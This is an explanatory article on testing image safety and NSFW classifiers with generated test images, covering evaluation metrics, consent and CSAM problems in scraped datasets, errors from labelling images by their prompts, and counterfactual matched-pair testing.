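# Testing NSFW image classifiers on generated images: what synthetic data captures and what it misses

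## What is an image safety classifier, and why test one on generated images?

An image safety classifier is a program that labels images safe or unsafe. Online platforms run these classifiers on pictures that users upload. Companies that offer text-to-image models run them on the models' output, to block unsafe pictures before users see them. "Unsafe" overlaps heavily with NSFW, "not safe for work". It mainly covers nudity and sexual content, but many research datasets also include violence, gore, self-harm and hate. The definition varies between studies. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of photographs and generated images, uses eleven categories from OpenAI's content policy for its image generator DALL·E, including spam and deception. NudeNet, a widely used classifier, covers only nudity.

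To measure how often a classifier errs, researchers need images with known labels. Real photographs of the relevant kinds are hard to collect lawfully and hard to share, and someone has to look at them. Many researchers therefore make their test images with a text-to-image model. The resulting score measures how well the classifier works on generated images, but the people who rely on it often want to know how well it works on photographs.

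### From image to score to label

Most classifiers first compute a score, usually between 0 and 1, that is higher when the model rates the image as more likely to be unsafe. The operator chooses a threshold that turns the score into a label. LAION, a nonprofit that publishes huge indexes of captioned web images, used different thresholds for two versions of its index Re-LAION-5B. For one version, LAION (2024) removed entries that scored above 0.95 and had suspicious keywords in their text, about 65 million out of 5.8 billion. For the stricter version, it lowered the threshold to 0.45 and removed about 176 million. The keyword condition accounts for some of the difference, but the scores were the same in both versions. Freepik's classifier, which *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) applied to generated images, has four output levels from "neutral" to "high", and the operator decides at which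 level to start blocking.

Classifiers differ more in how they arrive at the score. NudeNet takes the most direct approach, using a network trained from scratch on labelled photographs. During training, the network predicts a label for each photograph, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to bring the prediction closer to the correct label. Qu and colleagues tested a version built on Xception, an image-recognition network. *KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) describes NudeNet as a detector that locates specific body parts. A simple rule can then convert the detections into a label, for instance by marking an image unsafe if any part is exposed.

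A second family borrows most of its knowledge from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP turns any image into a list of numbers, a feature vector *f*, such that images with similar content get similar vectors. The developer leaves CLIP as it is and trains only a small classifier on top. In the simplest version the score is

*s* = σ(*w* · *f* + *b*),

where the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. LAION's NSFW_Detector works roughly like this. Q16, another member of the family, instead learns one vector for "morally positive" and one for "morally negative" and assigns each image to the closer one.

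Vision-language models, which take an image and text together and answer in words, need no training on a particular list of categories. The operator writes a policy and the model judges the image against it. Qu and colleagues tried three instructions: one asked only for a verdict, one added written definitions, and one also told the model to forget its own idea of what is unsafe. The models often replied with long sentences, so the researchers had to train another language model to sort the replies into safe, unsafe and uncertain. Specialised models such as LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma-2 are vision-language models tuned for safety judgements. They are slow. Panchal and colleagues measured 4,138 milliseconds per image for LlavaGuard and 35 for NudeNet on the same graphics card.

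NudeNet and NSFW_Detector were trained on real images, while MultiHeaded, a CLIP-based classifier that Qu and colleagues also tested, was trained on generated ones. A test set of generated images therefore resembles MultiHeaded's training data more closely than NudeNet's.

### Counting the errors

A small example is enough to define the usual measures. Panchal and colleagues picked 44 images from UnsafeBench in which the danger lies mainly in text written inside the picture, 25 of them unsafe and 19 safe. They compared KidsNanny, their own company's commercial moderation system, with ShieldGemma-2. Nobody outside the company has verified the results and the sample is tiny, so the figures serve here as arithmetic and not as a ranking. The published percentages imply these counts:

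| Classifier | Unsafe, flagged | Unsafe, missed | Safe, flagged | Safe, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KidsNanny | 25 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| ShieldGemma-2 | 21 | 4 | 14 | 5 |

*Recall* is the share of unsafe images that the classifier flags, which is 25/25 = 100% for KidsNanny and 21/25 = 84% for ShieldGemma-2. *Precision* is the share of flagged images that are actually unsafe, which is 25/33 = 76% for KidsNanny and 21/35 = 60% for ShieldGemma-2. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.86 for KidsNanny and 0.70 for ShieldGemma-2. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. In the same tests, a classifier called FalconsAI had 91% precision on the 1,054 images in UnsafeBench's sexual category but missed more than 59% of the unsafe ones.

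Precision also depends on the mix of images in the test. More than half of the 44 images are unsafe. If only one image in a hundred were unsafe and KidsNanny kept the same error rates, its precision would drop from 76% to about 2%, because the flagged safe images would far outnumber the unsafe ones. Ordinary safe photographs are much easier to classify than the 19 safe images in this test. Panchal and colleagues found that every classifier they tried passed about 99% of a collection of images without people. But even with perfect recall and a 1% false alarm rate, about half of all flags would be wrong if one image in a hundred were unsafe.

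*Robust accuracy* is the share of slightly altered images that the classifier still labels correctly. The alteration may be added noise, file compression, or a change computed to fool the classifier. Some studies divide by all the images, and others only by those the classifier labelled correctly before the alteration. KidsNanny, for example, labelled 36 of the 44 images correctly. If an alteration made it mislabel 9 of those 36 and corrected none of the other 8, its robust accuracy would be 27/44 = 61% by the first method and 27/36 = 75% by the second.

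These scores depend on how a classifier is tested as well as on the classifier itself. ShieldGemma-2's developers reported an F1 of 64.2% on UnsafeBench's sexual category. Panchal and colleagues got 76.7% with the same model, and suggest that the threshold, the instruction or the exact composition of the test set could explain the gap. These factors can change a score by twelve points even without a switch from photographs to generated images.

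### Why researchers generate their test images

Consent is the most broadly applicable reason to test on generated images. *Stop the Nonconsensual Use of Nude Images in Research* (Cintaqia, Arya and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 153 computing papers that used real nude images and found none that discussed whether the people shown had agreed. More than half of the papers printed nude images as examples, sometimes with the faces visible. Some researchers had collected images from forums known for circulating intimate images without consent, and one group used images described as coming from hidden cameras. Even someone who willingly posts a nude photograph has not agreed to its use in testing a detector.

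Cintaqia and colleagues propose a data trust rather than generated images. People would contribute nude and sexual images to the trust with ongoing, informed consent, and would help to govern it. The consent argument is therefore an objection to scraping, and it favours generated images only while no such trust exists.

Scraped collections can also contain images that are illegal to possess. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity, published *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, an analysis of the NudeNet dataset of more than 700,000 scraped images. Through image matching and manual review, the Centre found nearly 680 images that it knows or suspects to be abusive material of minors, more than 120 of which show identified or known victims. It searched only for material it already knew of, so the true number may well be higher. Even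 at 680, a random sample of 5,000 images from the dataset would contain about five. The dataset had been available on the file-sharing site Academic Torrents since June 2019. The Centre sent the site a removal notice, and the identified images are no longer available there. The Centre also counted more than 250 academic works that cited or used the dataset, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined more closely, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier.

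Mark Russo, an independent developer, unpacked the NudeNet dataset into his Google Drive to benchmark his own NSFW detector, a routine task in this field, 404 Media reported in *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* (2025). Google suspended his accounts, and he could not get back into them for months. His tip to the Canadian Centre led to the analysis.

LAION-5B, an index of some 5.8 billion links to web images, had gone through something similar two years earlier. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) compared its images with digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material and detected many hundreds of instances. Thiel's group, the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported the links to child protection organisations without viewing the content. LAION withdrew the index on 19 December 2023. It then matched every entry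 against more than 16 million fingerprints from child protection organisations, removed 2,236 links, and released the cleaned Re-LAION-5B on 30 August 2024. LAION regards 2,236 as an upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead by then. It had filtered the original index before release and concluded that filters alone cannot keep such material out. Spot checks are unreliable too, because a random sample of a million entries would contain, on average, fewer than one of the 2,236 links.

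This prohibition also applies to generated images. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026), which assesses whether a generative model has been specialised for abuse, presents its method as legally viable because it doesn't require producing illicit content. A generated test set can leave out illegal material, but it cannot include a synthetic substitute for it. Image generators can also depend on scraped data, since Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B.

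Researchers also have a more practical reason to use generated images, because a test set that nobody else may download is a poor basis for comparing classifiers. *Evaluation without Generation* reports screening its real adult images for illegal material, acknowledges that some might still show people who never consented, and commits to deleting the whole collection on publication. Qu and colleagues release UnsafeBench only on request and for research. If the people in the images are generated, other laboratories can rerun the test without circulating anyone's intimate pictures.

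Generated images can be as disturbing as real ones, so sparing annotators is a weaker reason to use them than it may seem. Labelling graphic images can harm people, and Qu and colleagues did all their own labelling to avoid exposing others. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) limited the manual review of graphic content to one annotator, so nobody could check the labels against a second opinion. Researchers can avoid looking at the images by labelling each one from its prompt, as *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) notes of several existing datasets, but some of the labels will be wrong.

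Control over content is probably the best scientific reason to test on generated images, because researchers can generate exactly the cases an experiment needs. *VETO* (2026), a paper on protecting images from AI editing, needed recognisable people as targets of defamatory edits. It generated fictional people with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, so it did not use real people.

### BODYBENCH, a test set without real people

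In *BODYBENCH*, Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) went further than most in avoiding real photographs. They tested protections that add faint noise to a photograph before its owner publishes it, which is meant to make later attempts to undress the person with AI fail. Testing such a protection means attempting the edit, and they rule out doing this to real photographs even with the person's informed consent, because it could still harm that person.

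Every person in BODYBENCH is generated. The set has 648 images, 3 for each combination of 2 genders, 27 nationalities and 4 backgrounds (a park, a street, a kitchen and a classroom). Each image shows an adult standing in a long-sleeved shirt and jeans. Because so little varies, a difference in results between two groups of images is easier to trace to a cause. Only one of the four protections the team audited worked, in one configuration, and only when the defender knew in advance exactly which region of the image the attacker would edit.

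BODYBENCH relies on a classifier, though it doesn't test classifiers. Qiwei and colleagues run NudeNet on each edited image and also measure visible skin to decide whether the edit has produced nudity. They warn that the protective noise may disrupt both measures, and they show cases in which the skin measure undercounts. Although the benchmark keeps real people out of its images, its results therefore depend partly on a detector trained on scraped photographs, from the collection that the Canadian Centre examined.

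A set of 648 people in the same clothes is a reasonable choice for comparing four protections under equal conditions. It would be very unrepresentative of the photographs people post, since it includes no crowds, beaches, children or text.

### Two target populations

Whether that oddness matters depends on where the classifier will be used. A test is meant to estimate the classifier's error rate on its *target population*, the images it will classify in use.

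A service that screens uploads receives mostly photographs, nearly all of them harmless. *No Safe Dose* (2026) ran four classifiers on 1.5 million real web photographs, and they flagged between 0.94% and 3.38% of them. Nobody checked those flags by hand, and no image had a score above 0.5 in the collection's own NSFW ratings, which suggests that someone had already filtered the collection. The true share of unsafe images on any given platform could be quite different. Still, a test set that is half unsafe and entirely generated differs from real uploads in both its share of unsafe images and the source of its images.

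When a company screens the output of its own image generator, generated images are a more direct test of the classifier than photographs, because they are what it will screen. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) describes a sensible check of this kind. Before measuring how often image generators produce unsafe pictures, the researchers had two people label 400 generated images and compared three classifiers with the labels the two agreed on. Stable Diffusion's safety checker matched those labels on 59.0% of the images, a classifier called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and a service called Moderation API, which the researchers chose, on 89.2%. Photographs would not have helped them choose, since the classifier only had to judge generated images. The main concern in this setting is whether the test images come from the same generator, and from the same kinds of request, as the images the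 classifier will screen.

Some test sets mix real and generated images. *SafeVision* (2025), which introduces a classifier that follows a written policy, includes a benchmark of 650 real and 2,213 generated images. Because more than three-quarters of the images are generated, a single accuracy figure for the whole set mostly reflects performance on generated images.

The difficult case, which is also common, is a classifier that scores well on generated images and will be used to screen photographs. The score may not hold for photographs if the test set lacks some kinds of image that the platform receives, or has too few of them. This is a *coverage gap*, and BODYBENCH's lack of beach images would be one if somebody used it to test a nudity classifier. Even if the kinds of image match perfectly, the score may not hold because the classifier errs more or less often on generated beach images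 than on photographed ones. This difference is a *rendering gap*. Adding beach images from the same generator would close the coverage gap but would not reduce the rendering gap.

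## Are the labels of a generated test set right?

The labels in a generated test set can be wrong, mainly because many researchers label each picture by its prompt, and a text-to-image model doesn't always draw what the prompt describes. In one study, people looked at 250 images made from sexually explicit prompts and found sexual content in 47.6% of them. If these images were labeled by their prompts, a perfect classifier would seem to miss more than half of them.

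### How researchers build a generated set

Most projects start with a list of concepts, words or short phrases for the kinds of content the set should contain. A language model expands each concept into several prompts. An image generator then makes one or more images per prompt, each from a different random seed, the number that sets the generator's starting noise. The researchers then remove duplicates and failed images, and each remaining image gets a label.

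The prompts can also come from users or from real images. I2P, a collection that many studies reuse, consists of 4,703 prompts that users of image generators wrote. *InGuard* (2026), an Alibaba paper on safeguards inside image generators, has a vision-language model describe real images and uses each description as a prompt.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 12,251 prompts for *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, had a language model rewrite them for clarity, and dropped near-duplicates. They then generated images with two models, checked the images by hand, and removed every prompt whose images lacked the intended content, which left 6,432 prompts. They measured 74.1% of the images from these prompts as risky, compared with 32.0% to 55.1% for five earlier prompt sets. Even after this filtering, about a quarter of the images are not risky, and labelling by prompt would mislabel them.

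Labels based on carefully filtered prompts also become less accurate with newer generators. *InGuard* ran older prompt sets through five recent generators and had a vision-language model judge the results. One of the sets, Six-CD, contains only prompts that had produced unsafe images in at least four of five attempts. On the recent generators, its sexual prompts produced sexual images 11% to 55% of the time, compared with 3% to 16% for I2P's sexual prompts. The share of correct labels therefore depends on both the prompts and the generator, so researchers have to measure it again when they change the generator.

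### Labelling by the prompt or by the image

Muneer and Woo (2025), in *Towards Safe Synthetic Image Generation On the Web*, assembled a million pairs of prompts and images to train and test a filter for image generators. Half of the pairs are labeled NSFW. For 180,000 of these, the researchers had a language model write image descriptions around words from a public list of about 1,600 offensive words, then fed the descriptions to a fast version of the generator Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) with its safety filters off. Another 300,000 images come from NSFW sentences found online, and the remaining 20,000 are examples altered to fool classifiers. The paper does not describe any check, by a person or a program, of whether each image matches its prompt.

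That is a large assumption for this word list, which includes insults about religion, disability and politics. An insult in a prompt may not show up in the picture at all. The size of the set doesn't help, because the errors all run in one direction and don't average out.

The safe half of the set contains 400,000 generated images from an existing collection and 100,000 photographs from Microsoft COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. Every photograph in the set is safe, so a classifier can get all of them right just by recognising that they are photographs. Muneer and Woo's classifier reads the prompt as well as the image, so it could also learn the labelling rule from the words. But they report 92.3% accuracy on prompts written by people, which is some evidence that it learned more than the quirks of its training set.

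The labels in Wukong-Demons, the dataset in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, are based on the images themselves. GPT-4o-mini, a vision-language model, listed 50 concepts for each of seven categories. The researchers then generated 20 prompts per concept and ten images per prompt. The dataset has 7,640 prompts and 76,400 images. GPT-4o-mini labelled every image yes or no for each category, and OpenAI's moderation model checked the labels. Where the two disagreed, GPT-4o-mini was given the moderation model's result and labelled the image again. The researchers checked about 10% of the images by hand, mostly the disputed ones, and report high agreement without giving a figure.

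By these labels, 54.29% of the images are unsafe, although every prompt aimed at unsafe content. In ten attempts, 90.26% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe image. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the average rate for those prompts, about six unsafe images in ten. The same division gives about four in ten for I2P. The same prompt can therefore produce a safe or an unsafe image depending only on the seed, and a label attached to the prompt can't capture that difference.

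Wukong also tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge of prompts without the images. Its verdicts matched the image labels in 73% of cases, on a test set that included harmless COCO captions. GPT-4o-mini had also supplied the image labels, so the 27% disagreement is nearly a direct measure of how often a labeller's verdict changes when it judges the image instead of the prompt.

A label based on the image itself can still be wrong. One published example shows two pictures of hands made from the same prompt. GPT-4o-mini described the first as artistic and the second as suggesting intimacy. Only the second counts as unsafe, and reasonable people could disagree with that.

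Wang, Hu and colleagues at Meta and several universities (2025) found in *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* that asking a vision-language model about safety rules gives unsatisfactory results. Vague rules leave many borderline cases, and long rules confuse the models. The models also draw unsupported conclusions from surrounding detail. For example, a bare upper body could lead a model to report that the lower body was unclothed too. Models can also miss content that their training led them to treat as unlikely. For this reason, one large model gave a low probability to fatal injuries for many pictures that showed them.

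Wang and colleagues got much better results by rewriting vague rules as checkable ones, asking about one rule at a time, and comparing the model's answer with its answer without the image. With one large model, this method reached 94.8% accuracy. The question used to label Wukong-Demons has none of these refinements. It lists seven category names without definitions and covers them all at once.

### What people saw in 1,500 images

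In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) had people label the images, which makes their study a better check on prompt labels than any comparison between two models. They took captions of news photographs and had a language model rewrite them to target one of five kinds of harm. They gave the original and rewritten captions to five openly available generators, two of which are community-modified versions marketed as able to produce NSFW images. Their sample of 1,500 images has 250 for each kind of harm and 250 from the original captions, spread evenly over the generators.

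At least four of the eight annotators rated each image. For each of the five harms, they rated it safe, mild, moderate or extreme, considering how graphic it was and whether it seemed to depict or promote the harm deliberately. The researchers averaged the ratings and counted everything from "mild" upward as unsafe.

| Content the prompt aimed at | Images that showed it | Counting only moderate or extreme | Lowest and highest generator | Annotator agreement (κ) |
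|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and gore | 89.2% | 85.2% | 74–98% | 0.85 |
| Sexual content | 47.6% | 38.4% | 32–66% | 0.85 |
| Hate speech | 46.0% | 27.6% | 28–70% | 0.61 |
| Harmful stereotypes | 43.6% | 32.0% | 34–66% | 0.62 |
| Self-harm | 34.5% | 22.9% | 4–60% | 0.80 |

The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when annotators agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. The annotators agreed well on sexual content, violence and self-harm. They agreed less on hate speech and stereotypes, where the meaning depends on symbols and cultural associations. For example, they disagreed about an image of a rally with British flags, and it isn't clear that such images have a single right label. All eight annotators have a Greek cultural background, so a more varied group might have agreed even less.

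Images generated from self-harm prompts often showed a different kind of harm. Only 34.5% showed self-harm, while 71.9% showed violence. Labeling these images by their prompts would be mostly correct in a test with just two labels, safe and unsafe, but about two-thirds of the labels would be wrong in a test of how well a classifier detects self-harm.

The unchanged captions gave much cleaner results, with more than 96% of their images safe in each of the five categories. *InGuard* similarly reports that its judge flagged at most 3.2% of the images in any group of benign prompts. Even a few errors matter, though, because if 2% of the images labelled safe are really unsafe, a perfect classifier will appear to have a false alarm rate of 2%. That is high for a service that screens mostly harmless uploads.

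Giakoumoglou and colleagues also had annotators judge whether each image could pass for a real photograph. For FLUX.1-dev, the most realistic of the five generators, annotators rated 63.3% of the safe images as clearly realistic but only 30.9% of the harmful ones. The drops for the other generators were smaller and not statistically significant, but some of these generators made few realistic images even when the content was safe, which left little room for a drop. Annotators rated about three-quarters of the images from AbsoluteReality, one of the community versions, as not realistic at all, whether safe or harmful. The rating combines the quality of the rendering with the plausibility of the scene, so part of the drop for FLUX.1-dev may reflect unlikely scenes rather than worse rendering.

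Automatic quality scores would not have revealed the drop. Two common ones had almost no correlation with the human ratings of realism, and in most categories both were higher for the harmful FLUX.1-dev images than for the safe ones. Filtering a test set with such a score may therefore not keep the images that look most like photographs.

### Three moderation systems against the human labels

Three moderation systems were tested on the same 1,500 images: OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon's Rekognition, and ShieldGemma-2. Each cell of the table gives recall, then precision, at a threshold of 0.5.

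| Content | OpenAI | Rekognition | ShieldGemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and gore | 68.6% / 93.4% | 63.4% / 93.7% | 37.2% / 59.3% |
| Sexual content | 30.4% / 98.2% | 70.7% / 64.7% | 20.1% / 10.0% |
| Hate speech | 4.3% / 3.5% | 6.8% / 100% | 56.0% / 22.4% |
| Harmful stereotypes | 8.2% / 5.2% | 0% / 0% | 31.7% / 9.9% |
| Self-harm | 14.9% / 93.3% | 64.9% / 17.5% | 58.5% / 9.4% |

Many of these recalls are very low, and Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest that this is probably partly because the images are synthetic, since the systems presumably learned mostly from real pictures. The study can't show this because it has no matching set of real unsafe images, and it used the real news photographs only as a reference for the quality scores. A system that finds 30% of generated sexual images might also find 30% of photographed ones.

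Several other explanations fit the numbers at least as well. OpenAI's system and ShieldGemma-2 have no category for hate speech or stereotypes, so the researchers used the highest score from any category. The systems' poor performance on this content is mostly because they weren't built to detect it.

Much of OpenAI's low recall on sexual content and self-harm comes from its threshold. Its system scores a random unsafe image above a random safe one 92% of the time for sexual content and 95% for self-harm, so a lower threshold would catch many more unsafe images.

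Measured recall also depends on where the line between safe and unsafe is drawn. When the researchers moved "mild" images to the safe side, OpenAI's recall on sexual content rose from 30.4% to 44.4% with no change to the system. The published percentages imply that the sample held roughly 60 mildly sexual images and that OpenAI's system flagged one of them. Whether the rest count as misses depends on the operator's policy, since an operator that permits suggestive poses would not want them flagged.

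On sexual content, ShieldGemma-2 ranked unsafe images above safe ones exactly half of the time, which is no better than chance. The same model did far better on UnsafeBench's sexual category in Panchal and colleagues' tests. Such a complete failure looks more like a problem with the set-up than an effect of generated images, although nothing in the study confirms this or rules it out.

### What prompt labels do to measured recall

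The effect of wrong labels on recall is easy to work out. Take *N* images whose prompts aimed at unsafe content, and let π be the share that really are unsafe. The classifier flags a share *r* of the π*N* unsafe images, which is its true recall. It also flags a share *f* of the (1 − π)*N* safe ones, which is its false positive rate. A test that labels by prompt counts every one of these flags as a correct detection, so

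apparent recall = π*r* + (1 − π)*f*.

On the sexual prompts, where π is 0.476, a classifier with a true recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% would have a measured recall of 0.476 × 0.90 + 0.524 × 0.05, or about 45%. On the gore prompts, where π is 0.892, the same classifier would score 81%. The whole difference comes from the labels, but someone who compared the two results might conclude that the classifier handles violence far better than sexual content.

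Wrong labels can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose a second classifier is worse on both measures, with a true recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 30%. Its apparent recall on the sexual prompts is 0.476 × 0.80 + 0.524 × 0.30, or about 54%, nine points above the better classifier. About half of the images labeled "unsafe" are safe, so wrongly flagging safe images raises a classifier's apparent recall considerably.

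In principle one can solve the formula for *r* and correct the result, but this requires hand-labelling a sample to estimate π and knowing *f* for the safe images that come from unsafe prompts. Those are often near misses, such as a clothed person in a suggestive pose, so *f* is probably higher for them than for ordinary safe pictures. The correction is also imprecise. With 250 checked images, sampling error alone means π could be anywhere between about 41% and 54%, so an apparent recall of 45% could correspond to a true recall of anything from 80% to an impossible 103%. Labelling the test images themselves is usually a better use of the effort.

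### Cleaning the set with a detector

Researchers who know that many of their prompts for unsafe images produce safe ones, but who can't check a hundred thousand images by hand, may use an existing detector and keep only the images it flags. This removes most of the safe images that would have been labeled unsafe because of their prompts. It also removes every unsafe image that the detector misses, and those images are the most useful for testing detectors.

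A detector used to clean a test set in this way has 100% recall on that set by construction. For another classifier, measured recall depends on how much its misses overlap with the detector's. Suppose two classifiers each catch 70 of 100 unsafe images, and the first does the cleaning, leaving only the 70 it caught. If the second classifier's misses are unrelated to the first's, it catches 49 of those 70, and its measured recall is a correct 70%. But if it catches 63 of those 70 and only 7 of the 30 removed images, its measured recall is 90%, although its true recall is still 70%.

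Labeling images by their prompts lowers measured recall, and cleaning raises it whenever classifiers tend to miss the same images. The two errors don't reliably cancel, because their sizes depend on unrelated factors.

It is hard to guess from classifiers' designs how similar their blind spots are. Zhang and colleagues filtered the output of an older version of Stable Diffusion with LAION's detector and, separately, with Q16, both of which work on CLIP's features. Without a filter, 97.6% of the explicit sexual prompts produced at least one risky image in two attempts. LAION's detector reduced this to 17.2%, but Q16 only to 83.4%. For prompts about weapons and conflict, LAION's detector reduced the figure only from 84.6% to 81.6%, while Q16 reduced it to 36.5%. A test set that kept only the unsafe images LAION's detector flags would therefore lose nearly all of its violent images, and one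 that kept only those Q16 flags would lose most of its sexual ones.

Even within one category, cleaning can change the share of images from each generator. On their full collection, Giakoumoglou and colleagues found that OpenAI's system flagged 45.8% of AbsoluteReality's images from sexual prompts and 10.4% of FLUX.1-dev's. In the hand-labelled sample, however, people found sexual content in 54% of the AbsoluteReality images and 66% of the FLUX.1-dev ones. A set cleaned with OpenAI's system would hold more than four times as many images from the less realistic generator as from the more realistic one. The researchers treat the flag rates as lower bounds on harmful content, which is sound given the system's high precision. They also take the rates to confirm that community-modified generators are more prone to sexual content, but FLUX.1-dev has the highest rate in their own human labels.

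Some studies use a detector's outputs as labels. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* did this to compare how often seven generators produce unsafe images, using 82,880 images (ten per generator for each of 1,184 prompts). The detector may agree with human labels well enough to show large differences between generators, but reusing its labels to test classifiers would be a mistake. If a classifier caught an unsafe image that the detector had missed, the correct answer would count as a false alarm, so no classifier could score better than the detector.

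Cleaning can distort the safe half as well. *On Synthetic Texture Datasets* (2024) describes how a large collection of surface textures was generated. Stable Diffusion's safety filter kept flagging images from these harmless prompts. The researchers switched the filter off to inspect the flagged images and found nothing explicit, but still left them out for ethical reasons. This does no harm in a texture dataset, but in a test set for classifiers it would remove the safe pictures that the filter gets wrong and make the false positive rate look lower than it is.

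Wukong-Demons includes both flagged and unflagged images, labelled by two models, so it avoids the crudest form of this problem. But people mostly checked images on which the models disagreed, so they rarely saw the ones both models got wrong. In Giakoumoglou and colleagues' test, OpenAI's system detected 14.9% of the self-harm images and 4.3% of the hate speech. If it performs similarly on Wukong-Demons, it will rarely catch images in those categories that GPT-4o-mini misses. Checking a random sample of the images both models labelled safe would have shown how many they missed.

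## What can generated images test better than photographs?

Generated images are most useful for finding out why a classifier errs. Suppose a nudity classifier wrongly flags many photographs of people in swimwear. It may be reacting to the bare skin, the pose or the beach. Photographs won't easily show which, because people mostly wear swimwear near water, so the skin and the setting tend to change together. A researcher can generate a few hundred images of people wearing the same swimwear in an office, or a few hundred of people wearing winter coats on the beach.

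Much of the work on such tests comes from general image recognition, where a classifier names the object in a picture, such as a plate or a dog. The methods and their problems also apply to image safety.

### Holding everything else still

*PUG* (2023) is a family of datasets from Meta's AI research group and its academic partners. The researchers built the scenes in Unreal Engine, the software behind many video games, so they controlled every object, background and camera angle. One of the datasets combines 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera orientations in every possible way, for a total of 215,040 images. The same 3D model of an elephant appears on a road and in a museum, so if a classifier recognises it only on the road, the background must be the cause. *PUG* contrasts this with NICO++, a collection of photographs for similar experiments, where the background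 is different in every image, so either the animal or its surroundings could be responsible when a classifier fails.

The drawback is that someone has to supply a 3D model of everything in the scene. Text-to-image models offer less control but far more variety. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used a sentence template to pair 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, for about 62,000 combinations. ObjectNet, an earlier collection of real photographs with controlled backgrounds, required 5,982 workers.

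Some of these combinations, such as a bench in a swimming pool, are rarely photographed. For image safety, the useful rare combinations are mostly *hard negatives*, safe images that resemble unsafe ones, such as a wrestling match or a medical picture. A random sample of uploads would contain few of each type, but a generator can make hundreds.

### Matched pairs

A *matched pair* consists of an image and a version of it that differs in one chosen way. Researchers often call the second version a *counterfactual image*, because it shows how the picture would have looked if that one thing had been different.

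Pairs need fewer images than two unrelated samples to measure the same effect. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of ordinary images and on 80% of images in some unusual style. With two unrelated samples of *n* images each and accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the variance of the measured difference is

[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n* = 0.25 / *n*.

With *n* matched pairs, only the pairs on which the classifier's two answers differ carry information about the change. Let *b* be the share of pairs where it is right on the original and wrong on the changed version, and *c* the share where it is the other way round. The drop in accuracy is *b* − *c*, and its variance is

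[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²] / *n*.

If *b* is 12% and *c* is 2%, the drop is again ten points, but the variance is 0.13/*n*. A standard error of 2.5 points requires 208 pairs, compared with 400 images in each of the two unrelated samples. If the change never helps the classifier, so that *b* is 10% and *c* is zero, 144 pairs are enough.

Pairing reduces the variance because an image that is easy or hard for reasons unrelated to the change tends to be so in both versions, and its effect cancels out. If the generator redraws the picture so freely that the two versions have nothing in common, *b* rises to 18% and *c* to 8%, the variance returns to 0.25/*n*, and pairing doesn't help.

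The better reason to use pairs is probably to avoid systematic differences between unrelated samples, since more images would reduce random error but not these differences. If the unusual style mostly appears in pictures with several people, and the ordinary images mostly show one person, even a million images of each won't separate the effect of style from the effect of the number of people.

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) automatically generates pairs from real photographs. One model captions the photograph, a language model changes one element of the caption, and Stable Diffusion edits the photograph to match, changing the rest as little as possible. The element may be the subject, another object, the background, an adjective, or the medium (such as photograph to painting). The researchers applied this to 15 ImageNet classes that classifiers are known to recognise partly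 by context. In one case, a classifier that had correctly recognised a dog sled no longer did so when the huskies were replaced with schnauzers. Background changes had the largest effect on average.

Passing a photograph through a generator might cause a classifier to make mistakes even if nothing in the scene changes. To check for this, Prabhu and colleagues had the generator reconstruct each photograph without an edit, a control that other tests on edited images should include. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, scored 79.86% on both the originals and the reconstructions, and 74.01% on the edited images. Three other networks lost 4 to 8 points after editing and almost none after reconstruction, so rendering alone doesn't explain the drop.

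Wrong labels might explain a good part of this six-point drop, though. Fifteen people rated a sample of 50 edits, and on average they considered the original label still plausible for 95% of the images. If ResNet-50 were marked wrong on the other 5% and were as accurate as before on the rest, its score would fall to 75.9%, which is about two-thirds of the measured drop. The 5% is a rough figure from a small sample, and Prabhu and colleagues consider such failures too rare to matter much, but a 5% label error rate is not small compared with a six-point drop.

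### Style and layout in UnsafeBench

In UnsafeBench, Qu and colleagues used the same approach on unsafe images. They had noticed that many of the generated images that classifiers got wrong were artistic depictions, and many were grids of four or nine small pictures. To test whether these features caused the errors, they started from 40 real images, 20 sexual and 20 violent. NudeNet and LAION's NSFW_Detector had correctly flagged the sexual images, and Q16 had correctly flagged the violent ones.

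Researchers had Stable Diffusion render each image as an oil painting at six strengths, from 0.1 to 0.6. They also made versions with 2 × 2, 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 grids of smaller images. This gave 240 artistic and 120 grid variations. They then checked the artistic versions for changes to the content itself, and kept 17 originals with 153 variations. On these, the three classifiers generally detected less as the painting effect grew stronger and the grids grew finer.

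The design is good, and the direction of the result is plausible. The manual check is perhaps the most informative part. Since 153 is 9 × 17, the researchers seem to have dropped an original and all its variations whenever any of them had gone wrong. If so, edits meant to change only the style also changed the content of 23 of the 40 images at one or more strengths. Without the check, an image whose wound had disappeared in the edit would still be labeled "unsafe", and a classifier that correctly passed it would seem to have been fooled by the style.

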